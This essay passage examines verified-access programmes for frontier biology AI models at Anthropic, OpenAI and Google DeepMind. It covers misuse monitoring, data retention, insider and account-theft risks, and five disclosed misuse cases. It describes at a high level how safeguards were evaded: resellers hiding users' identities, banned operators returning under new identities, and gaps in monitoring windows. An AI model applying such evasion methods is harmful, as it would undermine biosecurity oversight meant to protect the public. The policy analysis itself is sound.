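Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. It then deletes them unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. If someone worked on a harmful project for a year without being flagged, a reviewer would find only the last month of it. Anthropic is also introducing a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects trade secrets, and automated monitoring continues, but a dishonest institution would be reviewing its own conduct.

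Approved researchers may gain a good deal from access. One use is designing binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target in the body, as many drugs must. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of the protein binders Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in laboratory tests by outside organisations, compared with a typical 10–15%. On a later protein-design test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The two scores are close, so for this work the looser safeguards probably matter more to a scientist than the stronger model.

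OpenAI runs two programmes. The one described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general-purpose models. An organisation has to prove its identity and the applicant's authority to apply, and its research purpose must fit its institutional mission. It may then use the models only for the work in its approved application, which could be vaccine development, public health or supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insiders (such as access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks) and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

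OpenAI keeps its most capable biology models for the other programme, GPT-Rosalind. It launched in April 2026 for large US customers, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September. There are two tiers:

- Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments.
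- Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A customer with Discovery access needs a further review to get it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, each tier has its own biological safeguards, and monitoring is stricter for Discovery. Watching this less thoroughly vetted group more closely makes sense if the extra review in the other tier lowers the chance of malice. In both tiers, only authorised staff may use the models, and only for internal work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also describes access for vetted developers of pandemic defences and for selected US government and allied partners.

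Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, announced wider access in July 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) says it is giving trusted researchers its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) says governments and biosecurity organisations also get access, and reports more than 15 partnerships over the past year. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind monitors account behaviour. It is less clear from outside how it decides whom to trust and which requests it still blocks for them.

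All three companies rely heavily on institutions. Dario Amodei told an audience in June that drug companies handle dangerous material all the time and have protocols for it, "so we can piggyback on those protocols", The Irish Times reports. This is sensible up to a point, because a company that already screens its staff and controls access to its freezers has done work an AI developer could not easily repeat. But those protocols mostly control physical materials, so a scientist could still take home what he had learned from a model.

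### Insiders, stolen accounts and front companies

The 2001 anthrax letters are the best-known warning about insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

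If the FBI was right, the sender had a genuine scientific purpose and an employer that would have vouched for him, so no identity check would have kept him out. He would also have needed little help. The experts who pass vetting most easily used to have the least to gain from a chatbot, which made insiders somewhat less worrying, but the strongest models may now help experts too.

Malicious insiders are probably very rare. If a programme admitted all 150,000 biology PhDs in Luca Righetti's estimate and made every one of them capable of an attack, his rate of attempts would imply about one every 22 years. Real programmes are much smaller. However, someone planning an attack has more reason to apply than the average biologist, so the rate among participants could be higher than in the profession.

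Outsiders can also get in by using somebody else's account. If 500 organisations take part and each has a 2% annual chance of losing control of an account, the developer should expect about ten such losses a year. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials or pass access on to outsiders, but its 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse has no effect until the customer suspects something. The developer therefore still has to notice changes in how an account is used, such as questions on a new subject from an account previously used only to ask about cancer.

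A group with enough money can set up a real company instead of stealing an identity. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin on Tokyo trains in 1995, bought chemicals through companies it had set up. Such a company could easily meet OpenAI's requirement that research fit an "institutional mission" by writing its mission to match the research, although a new company with no publications or known scientists ought to attract more questions than a university.

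### The five cases of September 2026

The people in the five biology cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 seem to have been genuine scientists, which makes them harder to deal with than impostors. According to Business Standard, two cases involved grant applications for virus research, one linked to a military institute and the other to a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. A third involved bird flu research that Anthropic called clearly dual-use. The other two involved state-supported researchers working on toxins, largely for medical purposes.

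Several of these users hid something about themselves. The application linked to the military institute described its researchers as civilians. Some users reached Claude through intermediaries that concealed the users' identities or locations, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen customers. In one case, the operator returned with new identities after Anthropic banned the accounts. In one of the toxin cases, progress reports were vague about the biological agents involved, which Anthropic took as a sign of concealment.

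A verification programme would probably have turned away the reseller and discovered the military link, but it would not have revealed what the research was for. Anthropic could not tell either, and said the application from the state-associated laboratory showed how hard it is to identify harmful intent when the science has real uses. Anthropic's classifiers had not blocked that application, and Claude Opus 5 prepared all of it in about an hour.

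In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had given only limited help, because the classifiers had kept the researcher from using its more capable models. A verification programme that admitted him would have given him access to them. His credentials might well have been good enough, since he was apparently doing the kind of research such programmes exist to support.

A state with a secret weapons programme can offer better credentials than most honest applicants. It has real virologists, proper laboratories and officials who will confirm any claim in the application. Even after checking all of this, a developer must decide whether to trust the government, which is a political judgement that companies may not be good at making.

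The simplest answer is to exclude whole countries, as Anthropic's regional restrictions already do, but this blocks a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian, though some had dual-use potential. Excluding all 35 could still be right under the cut-off rule, because even if only one in 1,000 such projects served a weapons programme, the chance of malice would be far above one in a million. But the same reasoning would justify excluding almost any group with a few suspect members, and the honest scientists in it could do nothing to change that.

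Anthropic concluded from the cases that it needs both strong filters for high-risk content and programmes that verify researchers and their work. This seems right, because filters can stop a verified user from getting the most dangerous material, while verification gives investigators a real name and employer to follow up if suspicious activity is detected. Scientists who know they can be identified also have more to lose by attempting misuse.

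### Who is left out

In the worked example, the filter blocked 79% of harmless requests from people outside the programme, compared with 51% before vetting began. Those people include many working scientists, so the higher rate is harder to defend as fair than it would be if they were mostly hobbyists.

Small laboratories have trouble meeting the requirements for access. OpenAI's terms are written for an organisation with an insider-threat lead, separate duties for privileged staff and someone to review access. A five-person laboratory may have too few people to separate the duties. Independent researchers and people between jobs have no institution to vouch for them.

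Location matters even more. At launch, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though the company said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. GPT-Rosalind is open to organisations in other countries, but OpenAI's separate plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities. A scientist developing a Lassa vaccine in Nigeria would be unlikely to qualify for most of these arrangements.

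The programmes admit people mainly by how easily the developer can check them. This is also bad policy under the cut-off rule, which allows more risk where an answer is more valuable. Outbreaks often start in places with few approved institutions, where an answer may be far more valuable than the same answer at a drug company in Boston.

Cost is the easiest of these barriers to remove. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) that it would offer 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. The subscriptions do not help scientists when the filter blocks their requests.

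Defenders of verified access reply that without the programmes, a developer worried about weapons would probably keep its best biology model from everyone, and that making an American laboratory wait would not shorten the wait for a Nigerian one. The people left out can still use models that were recently the best available. This reply is good as long as access keeps widening, but it becomes weaker if well-funded American institutions always get each new model a year before everyone else, because grants and patents tend to go to whoever finishes first.

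Verified access could also slow science by making results harder to check. If a paper depends on an analysis by GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a reviewer without access cannot repeat it, and OpenAI's ban on external products prevents the authors from building a public tool on the model. The damage is smaller when the result can be tested without the model, as with Anthropic's protein binders, which outside organisations could test in the laboratory. Anthropic also plans to publish software improvements that Mythos 5.1 made to several biology models, which anyone could then use.

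### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

Verified access lets a few companies decide who may use the best tools for some kinds of biology. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. The companies also have commercial interests in the field. Hindustan Times describes Anthropic's own early research on cancer treatment and food allergies, and Google owns Isomorphic Labs. Either company could one day have to decide whether to give a competitor in drug research its best model. Nobody has shown that commercial interests have affected any decision so far, but a rejected applicant would have trouble finding out whether they had.

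Public bodies, rather than companies, could vet researchers. A government can check criminal records and confirm that a laboratory holds the licences it claims. It can also offer a right of appeal, which matters to honest applicants whom a company rejects by mistake. If one public body vetted researchers for every developer, scientists would have to apply only once, and someone rejected for good reason could not try another company.

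Governments have conflicts of interest too. They may favour their own scientists, or use access as a bargaining tool in disputes that have nothing to do with biology. As the export controls of June 2026 showed, a system that depended on one government's approval could leave researchers elsewhere without access overnight. A single register would also be a single point of failure, because every company would trust anyone wrongly admitted to it. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the sender worked for a government laboratory, so government employment does not prove that a researcher can be trusted.

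The British government took a different approach in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government's text, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit organisation that will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will work with the country's public-health, animal-health and defence laboratories.

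| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; it "will look to provide" trusted access |
| Basecamp Research, a UK company | Its AI models for biology, and expertise |

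The lab could reduce some of the unfairness. It plans to work with universities and public bodies in Britain and abroad, so scientists whom no American company has vetted might benefit from the restricted models through a joint project. It would also use some of the most capable biology tools for defence.

The companies will remain the gatekeepers, however. The announcement gives the lab trusted access but no part in deciding who else should have it. Up to two-thirds of the lab's initial support will come from two of the companies whose models it depends on, much of it as credit for their products. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to advise the prime minister on AI. With such close ties to the companies, the lab may get access quickly, but it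 would be badly placed to overrule them if they refused a British laboratory it thought deserved access.
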